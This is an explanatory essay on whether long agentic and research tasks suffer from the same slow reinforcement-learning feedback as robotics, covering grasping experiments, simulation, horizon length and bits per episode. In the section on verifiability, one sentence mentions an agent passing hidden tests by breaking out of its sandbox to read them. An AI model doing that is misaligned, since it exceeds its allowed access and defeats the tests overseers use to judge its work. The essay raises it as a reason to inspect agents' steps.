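# Do long agentic and research tasks share the slow-feedback problem of robotics?

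## How reinforcement learning gets feedback, and why robots get it slowly

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies now use it heavily to teach language models mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The method depends on scored attempts, which come slowly for some tasks. A robot arm has to move through real space, somebody has to put the objects back afterwards, and the parts wear out. People who follow AI disagree about whether systems that work for hours or days on software and research will have the same problem, which would affect how fast AI improves.

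### Learning from scored attempts

Suppose developers ask a language model to write a function that takes a date and returns the day of the week. The model writes eight answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A test program runs each answer on a list of dates, and only two of the eight get every date right.

Each of the eight tries, from the exercise to the score, is an *episode*, or *rollout*. The score is an *outcome reward* because it comes once, at the end, as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The *pass rate* is the share of tries that succeed, which here is two in eight, or 25%.

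Training then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A common method compares each attempt with the average of its group. The average score here is 0.25, so a passing answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm shifts the weights so that the word choices in the two passing answers become somewhat more probable and those in the six failing answers somewhat less. Over many exercises, the pass rate rises. If all eight answers fail, the average and every difference are 0, so the weights don't change, which means a model can learn this way only if it sometimes succeeds.

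Before reinforcement learning, language models go through *pre-training*, in which they predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Because the text already contains the right answer, the model gets a correction at every token and doesn't have to wait for an attempt to finish. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce its own attempts, and an answer of a thousand tokens may earn only a single pass or fail. This hardly matters for the weekday exercise, since the tests run in seconds and the developers can run thousands of copies at once, but it is a bigger problem for robots.

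### Practice on real robots

Picking up an object is one of the simplest useful tasks for a robot arm, and Google used it to test learning at scale. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months for *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, with between 6 and 14 arms running at a time. That is about 13,000 attempts a day, or one to two thousand per arm.

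To get even that many, the team had to build scoring and resetting into the equipment. A grasp counted as a success if the fingers stayed more than a centimetre apart after closing. That check missed thin objects, so the arm also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it was holding. The bins had sloped sides to keep objects from wedging in the corners. People only switched the system on and swapped the objects. Arms that moved at random still picked something up in 10 to 30% of attempts, so there were successes to learn from on the first day, unlike in a task such as folding a shirt, which random movement would never accomplish.

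Levine and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp, which they say can be interpreted as a type of reinforcement learning. The failure rate fell as the training data grew. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed on 47.5% of 30 grasps at unfamiliar objects. With a quarter of the data it failed on 36.7%, with half on 25%, and with all of it on 17.5%. The success rate did not clearly exceed that of their hand-engineered system until at least halfway through the data collection, about a month in. The grippers also wore down unevenly during the collection, and by the end they had visibly different shapes.

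Two years later Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, reached 96% success on objects that the robots had never met, using seven arms and 580,000 grasps from four months of experiments. The reward was about as plain as a reward can be: 1 if the arm held an object above a certain height at the end of the episode, 0 if not. (They put the total at about 800 robot hours, which would mean a grasp every five seconds, so the hours are best read loosely.)

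Much of their method is designed around how slowly robot trials produce data. Collecting new attempts on a wide range of objects after every change to the weights was impractical, so the algorithm kept relearning from old attempts, including those of earlier and worse versions of the controller. Training on this reused data reached a grasp success rate of 87%. Another 28,000 grasps, made by the current controller while it trained, raised the rate to 96%. This nine-point gain took less than 5% more data, probably because the fresh attempts exposed the controller's own mistakes, as Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest. That is a difficulty for any slow task, since fresh attempts take a long time to collect.

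In these experiments, each score came quickly because a grasp takes only seconds. Collecting many scores was slow because there were few robot arms, and an arm can't be copied like a program.

### Practice in simulation

The obvious way to get feedback faster is to use a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. A simulator can run faster than real time, in as many copies as the available computers can handle, and it resets on command. It also tracks the exact position of every object, which makes each attempt easy to score.

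OpenAI took training in simulation about as far as anyone had at the time. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand to manipulate the puzzle without any practice on a real cube. A standard software solver worked out which faces to turn, while the network learned the finger movements. Over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 worker machines with 32 processor cores each, the network accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The simulator also gave richer rewards. The controller earned points for progress towards the next position and 5 more for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the cube. A score for intermediate steps is called a *process reward*, and calculating one in a simulator takes almost no extra computation.

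The team ran ten trials per controller on the real hand. The best controller got through half of a full scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%, using a cube with internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the angles from cameras, those figures fell to 20% and zero. To make resets easier, each trial began with a solved cube and worked towards the scramble, which is equally hard but meant that nobody had to scramble the cube correctly before each trial.

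Roboticists call the loss of performance between simulator and reality the *sim-to-real gap*. Akkaya and colleagues measured it on an easier task, turning a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. A controller trained with hand-tuned simulator settings averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. To narrow the gap, they varied the simulator's physics from episode to episode and widened the variation automatically as the controller improved, so that reality would look like one more variant. After much longer training, the best controller trained this way averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 in reality, which reduced the loss from more than nine tenths to about a third.

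The gap between simulation and reality can also reopen. A controller from the team's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When the team reran it, it averaged 4.0. They thought this was probably because both the hardware and the simulation had changed in the meantime.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, explains why touch is so hard to simulate. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on changing contacts, slight deformations, and friction from microscopic variations in the surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Wear makes this worse, because a simulation that fits a new gripper fits it less well after a month of work.

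Some researchers now replace hand-written physics with a *learned world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. Such a model can learn effects that nobody knows how to write as equations. But it has to learn them from recordings of real contact, so for manipulation it still depends on how much real data there is.

### The data gap and the replies to it

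Goldberg estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model. In *teleoperation*, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while the system records the video and every joint position. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

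He means this as a provocation, and most of his essay is about closing the gap. He proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they can collect data on the job. He says Ambi's package sorters gathered 22 years of data in four years.

Other companies have also collected data quickly. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collected more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of robotics data in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. In November 2025, the robotics start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours (31 years) in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In April 2026, it reported half a million hours (57 years) for its next model, GEN-1. In Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data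 Gap*, Goldberg still describes a massive shortage of data, above all for dexterous work.

Generalist's two figures imply that its data doubled in about six months. If that pace held, robot data would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years' worth in about five years. Two figures from one company are weak evidence for a forecast, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Still, Goldberg's figure measures the gap on one date and is a poor guide to how long closing it will take.

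The kind of data matters more here than the amount. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the "data hands" that Generalist relies on, wearable pincers that record people as they do manual work. Most of this data is closer to pre-training text than to scored attempts by a robot, because the recording already contains a movement that works. After learning from it, a robot needs trial and error mainly to correct what imitation gets wrong, much as the last 28,000 grasps were used for correction in 2018.

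The company's own results suggest that this saves a lot of robot time. Generalist claims 99% success on certain tasks, up from about 64% for its previous model, with roughly one hour of robot-specific data for each new task (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). At 99%, a robot that packs 1,000 boxes a day would still fail on about ten of them. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 cannot solve every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99% (The Robot Report).

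Roboticists are split on whether more data will be enough. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) publishes a debate from their main conference in May 2025, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports the positions. Russ Tedrake, arguing for data, described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the set of demonstrations grew, it began to recover from its errors in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and physical tasks vary without end. Leslie Kaelbling warned that without explicit models, engineers risk systems that "work, until they suddenly don't".

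Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, rejects the shared premise. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he calls robotics fundamentally an algorithms problem. He argues that the hardware is good enough, because people learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, and that a program that learned as quickly as a person would not need to train on thousands of homes' worth of laundry. The time a robot takes to learn is the number of attempts it needs multiplied by the time each one takes, and Patel thinks the main problem is the number of attempts. If he is right, better learning algorithms would speed up robot learning even if every trial stayed as slow as it is now.

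### From the arm to the screen

Patel had raised a similar difficulty for software half a year earlier. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected reliable *computer-use agents* by the end of 2026. These are AI models that operate a computer over many steps through its screen and programs, as a person would. In their example, the agent would do a tax return by searching the user's email and purchases, writing to people for missing invoices, sorting the expenses and filing the form.

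Writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) in June, Patel bet against them and gave even odds of an agent doing his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. He argued partly that there is no large stock of recorded computer use for pre-training like the one that existed for text, and that images of a screen take more computation to process. He acknowledged that he was not an AI researcher and that training on text might already teach a model a lot about how software works. His other reason was that episodes are long. A robot's grasp succeeds or fails in seconds, but the agent, he wrote, has to do two hours of work "before we can even see if it did it right", and he expected that to slow progress.

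## The argument for a slowdown and the parts of feedback cost

Patel had expected AI progress to slow, but by spring 2026 it was still fast and perhaps speeding up. His *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $20,000 for essays of up to 1,000 words on any of four questions, one of which asked what his earlier reasoning had missed. He had two reasons to expect a slowdown. First, as tasks get longer, a model has to do "many days' worth of work" before anyone can see whether it did the work correctly, so each unit of computation yields less feedback. Second, AI companies had multiplied the computation they spent on reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, and they couldn't repeat such a large increase straight away.

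Patel received more than 600 essays, but all three winners chose other questions. Some bloggers posted their own answers, and they disagree about which step of the argument failed.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Skill at long tasks needs training on long episodes.
2. A long episode costs more than a short one and teaches no more.
3. No cheap substitute for the real outcome is faithful enough to train on.
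4. Growth in computing power and efficiency cannot cover the difference.

If all four are true, progress slows as tasks get longer. In his version, Patel adds the condition that developers still use a "naive policy gradient". Policy gradient methods include the group comparison described earlier.

AI companies are partly betting that long training episodes are unnecessary. According to Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, they train models on millions of checkable tasks and hope that this produces a general ability to keep working on an open-ended problem for weeks. He doubts it will. He bases this on a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short stretches of text may do worse on long ones. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into this. Amodei was talking about how much text a model can process at once, which is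 only part of what it takes to carry out a long plan.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that models became better at long tasks for reasons other than intelligence, such as a larger working memory, practice with common tools, or persistence. He points to an Apple paper in which models failed at a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. He thinks they declined to try after recognizing that the solution took hundreds of steps. Developers might be able to fix this lack of persistence easily. But he guesses that models became more persistent because companies trained them on longer and longer records of agents at work, which would support the premise that long tasks need long training.

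12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* credits pre-training instead. On this view, pre-training determines how capable a model can become and reinforcement learning only brings it up to that level, so the big jumps came with newly pre-trained models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. If so, longer episodes slow only one of several sources of progress. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each source contributed.

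The second premise, about cost, is partly arithmetic. An agent that works without a break finishes 30 two-minute attempts in an hour, but only half of a two-hour attempt, so it gets a sixtieth as many scores. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, the OpenAI co-founder said that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution, and that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it learns nothing until it submits that solution. The single grade then applies to every step. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was.

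Sutskever thinks a *value function*, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going, could shorten the wait for feedback. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and then finds that it is hopeless could get a penalty for choosing it, long before submitting an answer. Patel objected that attempts can unfold in so many ways that it may be hard to train a network to estimate what a half-finished one is worth. In programming, for instance, a wrong idea often comes before the right one. Sutskever expected deep learning to handle this. He also said that a value function only saves computation, because developers could reach the same result without one, more slowly.

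Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a related reply in the comments on Patel's (2025) essay. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He expects developers to compensate with many practice environments and a lot of computation wherever feedback is scarce.

In the same essay, Patel wrote that the computing power used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing beyond the decade. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, so a company whose computing power grows at that rate can keep running the same number of episodes even if the computation each one needs also doubles every six months. If the computation per episode grows faster than that, the company has to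 become more efficient or take computation from something else.

A company can expand reinforcement learning by taking computation from the rest of training, but only up to a limit. If it uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning, moving to an even split raises that amount fiftyfold, and after that the amount can at most double. Sutskever believed that companies already used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, though he was going by posts on Twitter.

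Efficiency is harder to put a limit on. Goedecke argues that the efficiency of complex software depends more on avoiding mistakes than on clever ideas, and that fixing mistakes might make up for the extra cost of long tasks. His example is a second-hand story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format with too little precision. One bug is weak evidence of how much waste is left to remove.

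Goedecke also allows that progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, because people easily spot the mistakes of a system less able than themselves but struggle to rank systems near or above their own level. Measurements of the tasks that models complete partly guard against this error, and they show faster growth. But they can't show how fast progress would have been if every task took ten minutes, so long episodes could still be slowing training while other improvements more than make up for it.

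### What slow feedback consists of

Feedback can be slow for several reasons, and a task can have one of them without the rest. *Feedback latency* is the time from the start of an attempt to its score. *Feedback throughput* is the number of scored attempts per day across all parallel copies. Google's robot arms had low latency but also low throughput, because there were so few arms. Cost per attempt also limits throughput, since a company whose software can run in a million copies may only have the budget for a thousand.

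Developers also need to reset the task, which is impossible when it depends on a real event such as an election. Coding agents usually work in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that a program can return to exactly the same starting state.

Even after a reliable score arrives, it may be hard to tell which decision earned it. Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, contrasts two kinds of large task. When several agents each inspect a different file of code, they can work separately and report back to a coordinating agent. When one agent investigates a failure through a series of dashboards and logs, a single misreading near the start can send every later step in the wrong direction. A fail at the end doesn't show where the trouble began. If developers can reset the task, they can replay it from an early step with one choice changed and compare the results,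 so a task that is hard to reset is usually hard to learn from in this way as well. (Garg runs Theta Software, which builds such training environments, so he has a commercial interest in their being difficult to design.)

The remaining property is *verifiability*, meaning how easily and reliably someone can score a finished attempt. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argued in July 2025 that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability. Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check. Anybody can propose a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and the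 score ranks solutions rather than only passing or failing them.

He supports this by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. This record is therefore weak evidence of how AI does on work that is hard to check.

Wei's limit of a few seconds applies only to the check. If an agent spent two days writing a program that a test suite then checked in five seconds, the check would meet the limit, but developers would still wait two days for the score. Wei does call speed of iteration critical, and he gives it as the reason digital progress has been so much faster than physical progress.

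Patel thinks verifiability is only half of what matters. He was puzzled that computer use had improved more slowly than programming, although it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. He attributes the difference to computer use lacking what he calls *grindability*. A task is grindable if developers can reset it and run many attempts in parallel under the same conditions. A thousand agents can each try to add the same missing feature to their own identical copy of a program, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Copies of popular websites would remove much of this obstacle, but building them took a lot of labour when Patel wrote.

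Grindability can't fully explain computer use, since Patel also lists the shortage of visual data and the large size of video as causes. The distinction is more useful for the tasks he discusses next, such as building a business, winning court cases or getting a candidate elected. Their results are fairly easy to recognise but may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with small changes to learn which speech won the election.

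A task can also be both grindable and hard to verify. A model can write a thousand essays from one prompt under identical conditions, but, as Wei observes, checking an essay's facts may take longer than writing it.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder to check. Garg's example of a long task is an agent that repairs a failed software deployment. A list of the agent's actions shows that it requested a new deployment but not that the system now works, so the judge has to inspect the system itself. Checking the end result isn't always enough either, because an agent can pass hidden tests by breaking out of its sandbox and reading them, which only an inspection of its steps would reveal.

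### Three clocks

"A task that takes a week" can refer to three different lengths of time, and they have different effects on training.

Human time is how long a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses it to define a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As Garg explains, a horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long the agent runs.

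An agent can finish a task in far less time than a person would need. Garg describes an analyst who has to change the colours throughout a huge spreadsheet, which could take days by hand. An agent can do it with a short script. The time a person needs is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent takes, and developers may wait only a few hours for Patel's "many days' worth of work".

*Irreducible waiting time* is the part of an episode that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as a training run, a chemical reaction or a person's reply. In the tax example, the agent has to write to people for missing invoices and wait for their replies.

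An agent might take four hours to do a job that takes a person 40. Making the agent ten times faster would cut that to 24 minutes. If the job also includes a two-day wait for a customer, the same speedup cuts the total by only about 7%, from 52 hours to 48.4. Faster models and chips therefore help much less when a job includes a long wait, though people would call both versions a week's work.

### How latency limits the number of updates

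In the simplest training schedule, developers wait for every episode in a batch to end, update the model's weights and start the next batch. This schedule allows about 52,560 updates a year if episodes last ten minutes, 365 if they last a day, and 12 if they last thirty days.

Running copies in parallel doesn't increase the number of updates developers can make in a year. With 1,000 copies, they would collect about 52.6 million scores a year from ten-minute episodes and 12,000 from thirty-day episodes, but the thirty-day episodes would still allow only 12 updates. With 13,000 copies working on one-day episodes, they would match the daily number of attempts by Google's robot arms, but they could act on the results only once a day.

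Extra copies make each update more accurate, because the scores come from a larger sample. But every attempt in a batch comes from the same version of the model, and the developers have to run the improved version to find out what it gets wrong. Google's 2018 grasping experiments showed that a few fresh attempts can help a lot.

If a skill took 1,000 updates to learn, this schedule would take a week with ten-minute episodes, nearly three years with one-day episodes and 82 years with thirty-day episodes. These figures describe the worst case, in which nobody does anything about latency. Developers can overlap episodes with updates so that training continues while slow attempts are still running.

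### Six tasks compared

Machine learning experiments vary widely in these respects. Zero to Mastery's *AI & Machine Learning Monthly Newsletter* for March 2026 describes autoresearch, a script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent experiment on a small language model. The agent changes the training code, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result improves. It runs about 12 experiments an hour. A frontier training run, the kind that produces a company's next leading model, takes far longer and costs too much for the company to run hundreds for comparison.

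Ratings for whole categories of work are necessarily rough, since one bug takes a minute to fix and another a week. Even so, a robot grasp and a multi-day software project have nearly opposite problems. The grasp can be scored quickly and clearly but needs equipment that nobody can copy, while the project is easy to copy but slow to score. Choosing a research direction rates as difficult in every column.

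| Task | Latency | Cost per attempt | Reset | Parallel attempts | Verifiability | Tracing success to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot grasp | Seconds | Low | Partial: objects move and parts wear | One per arm | High | Easy |
| Bug fix | Minutes | Low | Exact | Thousands | High if the tests cover the bug | Fairly easy |
| Multi-day software project | Hours, or days if people must reply | Medium | Exact for code, not for its users | Many, if the budget allows | Medium: tests miss some faults | Hard |
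| Small training run | Minutes to hours | Low to medium | Nearly exact | As many as the chips allow | High | Easy with one change per run |
| Frontier training run | Weeks to months | Very high | Possible, but rarely affordable | One or a few | High for prediction error, medium for usefulness | Hard: many changes at once |
| Choice of research direction | Months to years | High: includes the experiments that follow | None: the field moves on | Few | Low | Very hard |

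## How much a long episode can teach

The second premise in the argument for a slowdown is that a long episode uses more resources than a short one but teaches no more. Forecasters relied on a version of this idea years before Patel asked why progress hadn't slowed.

### Effective horizon length

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model capable of that, and then when a developer could afford it. She used the human brain as a guide to the model's size. From the size she estimated how many data points the model would need, because researchers had measured how the two relate in existing networks. Those measurements didn't show how much experience goes into one data point.

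Cotra explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a language model gets feedback on each word it predicts, so a data point can be a single word. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student might work on a mathematics problem for an hour before looking up the answer. At the extreme, an animal lives for years before it reproduces or doesn't, and its whole life is one data point for evolution.

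Cotra calls this quantity *effective horizon length*. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines it as roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. It is measured in *subjective seconds*, each being the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. A person reads three or four words a second, so 3,500 words is about 1,000 subjective seconds for a language model, however quickly its chips process them.

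Her estimate for this kind of training was a multiplication:

training computation = computation per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

Doubling the horizon doubles the total computation needed for training. Cotra gave the example of a video game with a blank screen inserted after every normal frame. The player still has to process the blank frames, so she expected training to take twice as much computation.

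Since nobody knew the right horizon, she used three ranges. Computation is in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Horizon | Length of one data point, in subjective time | Central estimate of training computation | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
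| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

The other 35% of the weight went to different methods and to the chance that all the estimates were too low. Moving from the short range to the long one raised the estimate by a factor of 100,000.

Filan asked whether a long horizon was much the same as noisy feedback, and Cotra answered that the two need different remedies. Suppose a model labels photographs, and a coin flip decides whether it finds out if each label was right. It needs more photographs, but it can label them all at once because no label depends on the one before. Making coffee, however, requires walking to the kitchen, putting the pot on, waiting for it to boil and pouring it, in that order. The result may be clear, but it comes only at the end. Running more copies in parallel doesn't shorten the sequence, though rewarding each completed step would bring feedback sooner.

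In 2022 Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she put more weight on short horizons. She had originally thought that a world-changing model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would require long data points, each one an attempt to master something like an unfamiliar video game from scratch. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she argues that a model that automates most of AI research would be enough, even if it learns inefficiently, and that short data points might suffice to train one. Her revision weakens the premise that long tasks need long training, but she had seen little evidence that training on long data points had become any cheaper.

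Attempts to make the multiplier precise have made little progress. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch AI compares balancing a pole, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. Taken literally, this difference would mean that learning to run a company takes up to 100 million times more computation. But a person learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback within days, and developers can likewise do most of a model's training on short tasks and use long ones sparingly. The researcher tentatively concludes that horizon length can't predict training computation in practice.

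A large multiplier matters less if computation grows quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast with what followed and finds that the choice of horizon made little difference. The main error was about algorithms, which improved much faster than she had assumed. Her figures implied that *effective computation*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, while more recent estimates put the growth at 10.7-fold. A thousandfold increase in horizon, say from one minute to 17 hours, would take about three years of growth at the higher rate and about five and a half at the lower. Even three years would be a serious delay, because developers would have to use all of that growth for longer episodes.

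### Counting the bits in a score

Cotra counted data points without asking how much information each one contains. Information theory sets an upper limit. One *bit* is what somebody learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. If a model's pass rate is p, the score of one attempt carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p), so rarer results carry more, and the formula averages the two according to how often each happens. At a pass rate of 50% the answer is exactly 1 bit. At 25%, as in the weekday exercise, it is 0.81. It drops to about 0.08 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%, because nearly every attempt fails and one more failure is no surprise. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, which makes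 it slow to train from good to highly reliable. The length of the attempt doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

Toby Ord, who wrote the essay on inefficiency for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared this limit with pre-training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has already read a great deal can guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token adds about 3 bits late in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, he started from DeepSeek's R1, one of the few leading reasoning models with published figures, which used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem. At a round 10,000 tokens per problem, the model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed that an attempt produces a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million.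 By these estimates, pre-training provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the mathematics problems and 3 million times as much as the agent tasks.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, though he doubts that a finer score would add more than a few useful bits. Some bits are also more valuable than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, while much of the pre-training data is no more useful than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord suspects that the shortage of information will mostly affect the breadth of models' abilities. Pre-training on everything gave models abilities that developers hadn't expected, and he predicts fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, which improves the skills that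 developers choose to train.

Patel added that Ord's comparison covers only half of the problem. He wrote the whole of it as an identity:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Each scored episode is one sample, so longer episodes provide fewer samples per FLOP. A pass rate far from 50% also reduces the bits per sample. At a pass rate of 1%, a million-token task yields 0.08 bits per million tokens, one-twelfth of Ord's limit.

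Patel thinks models spend most of their training at low pass rates. He assumes that every tenfold improvement in pass rate takes the same amount of computation, so going from 1 success in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Some readers objected that the scaling laws he relies on describe how a model's errors shrink and don't apply to pass rates in this way. The identity holds even if they are right, but it is uncertain how much of training happens at low pass rates.

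Developers can also partly control the pass rate by choosing tasks that the model completes about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. In games, a program playing an equally good copy of itself wins about half the time, however strong it gets. At that pass rate, each episode yields close to 1 bit of information and is inefficient only because it is long.

Running many attempts at the same task helps less than one might expect. The pass-or-fail scores of K attempts can carry up to K bits, but only the number of passes matters for judging how hard the task is for the model. That number has K + 1 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits, or about 3.2 bits for eight attempts and 10 for a thousand. Attempts at one task are also all affected by that task's peculiarities. If the scores of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, even a million attempts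 provide no more information about the model's general ability than single attempts at ten unrelated tasks. Developers who want to train models on long work therefore need many different long tasks, each of which somebody has to build.

### Few bits, but about the goal

Reinforcement learning works very well on language models, though judging by these numbers it should barely work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to explain why in July 2026. He observes that it can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that strong gains sometimes appear within about ten, whereas pre-training achieves practically nothing in ten updates.

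Millidge's explanation is that the bits carry different information. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict every token, including turns of phrase and variable names that don't affect whether a program runs. For somebody who only wants the program to run, most of this information is noise that obscures the useful part. A pass or fail is a single bit, but it is entirely about the goal. Training on it changes one skill a lot, while a comparable amount of pre-training changes thousands of skills very slightly.

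Millidge supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with another method, in which developers collect a model's successful attempts and train it to predict them token by token. If information per token were decisive, the second method should work far better, but he says it works worse. This suggests that counting tokens is a poor measure of what a model learns. The comparison is weaker evidence about pre-training, because a model has little to learn from predicting text it wrote itself, whereas text written by people contains a lot that it doesn't know.

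Ten updates can also provide far more than ten bits, up to 10,000 if each update uses 1,000 attempts and the pass rate is 50%. But the number of updates still matters for slow tasks. If developers wait for every attempt to finish before each update, ten updates take ten days with one-day episodes and about ten months with thirty-day episodes. Millidge calls his argument speculative and gives no measurements. Gains seen on shorter tasks may not come as quickly on tasks that last for days.

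He also observes that reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to attempts that come from an older version of the model, which makes long episodes look worse. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the weights can make training collapse. Google's grasping robots, by contrast, could learn mostly from old attempts. If an agent works for a day while training continues, its attempt is out of date by the time anyone can score it. Developers can keep updating the model while episodes run to avoid waiting, but they risk making training unstable.

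### Tasks that the model almost never completes

Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information. He thinks it succeeds because a pre-trained model already behaves almost as developers want, so a few well-targeted bits can be enough to produce the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model English from scratch.

His reply therefore helps little with tasks that the starting model almost never completes. At a pass rate of 0.1%, all eight attempts in a group fail more than 99% of the time, and when they do, comparing them leaves the weights unchanged. Developers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a million tokens per attempt, that is 3 billion tokens, possibly for only one success.

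Long tasks tend to have low pass rates because there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result. It completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only 0.7% of tasks with 500. Each attempt at the longer task uses five times as much computation and provides about a seventeenth of the information, so the same amount of computation yields about 80 times less information. This example is harsher than most actual work, because real agents can notice and fix many of their mistakes. But it shows how length can reduce both the samples per FLOP and the bits per sample.

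Developers may be able to get around this problem by training on shorter tasks first. If practice on the 100-step tasks makes each step 99.9% reliable, the agent completes 61% of the 500-step tasks, which is close to the ideal pass rate for learning. Developers can then train on those and move on to longer ones. They can also raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, through what Millidge and others call *mid-training*. In mid-training, the model keeps learning to predict existing text, chosen to resemble the behaviour developers want, until it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

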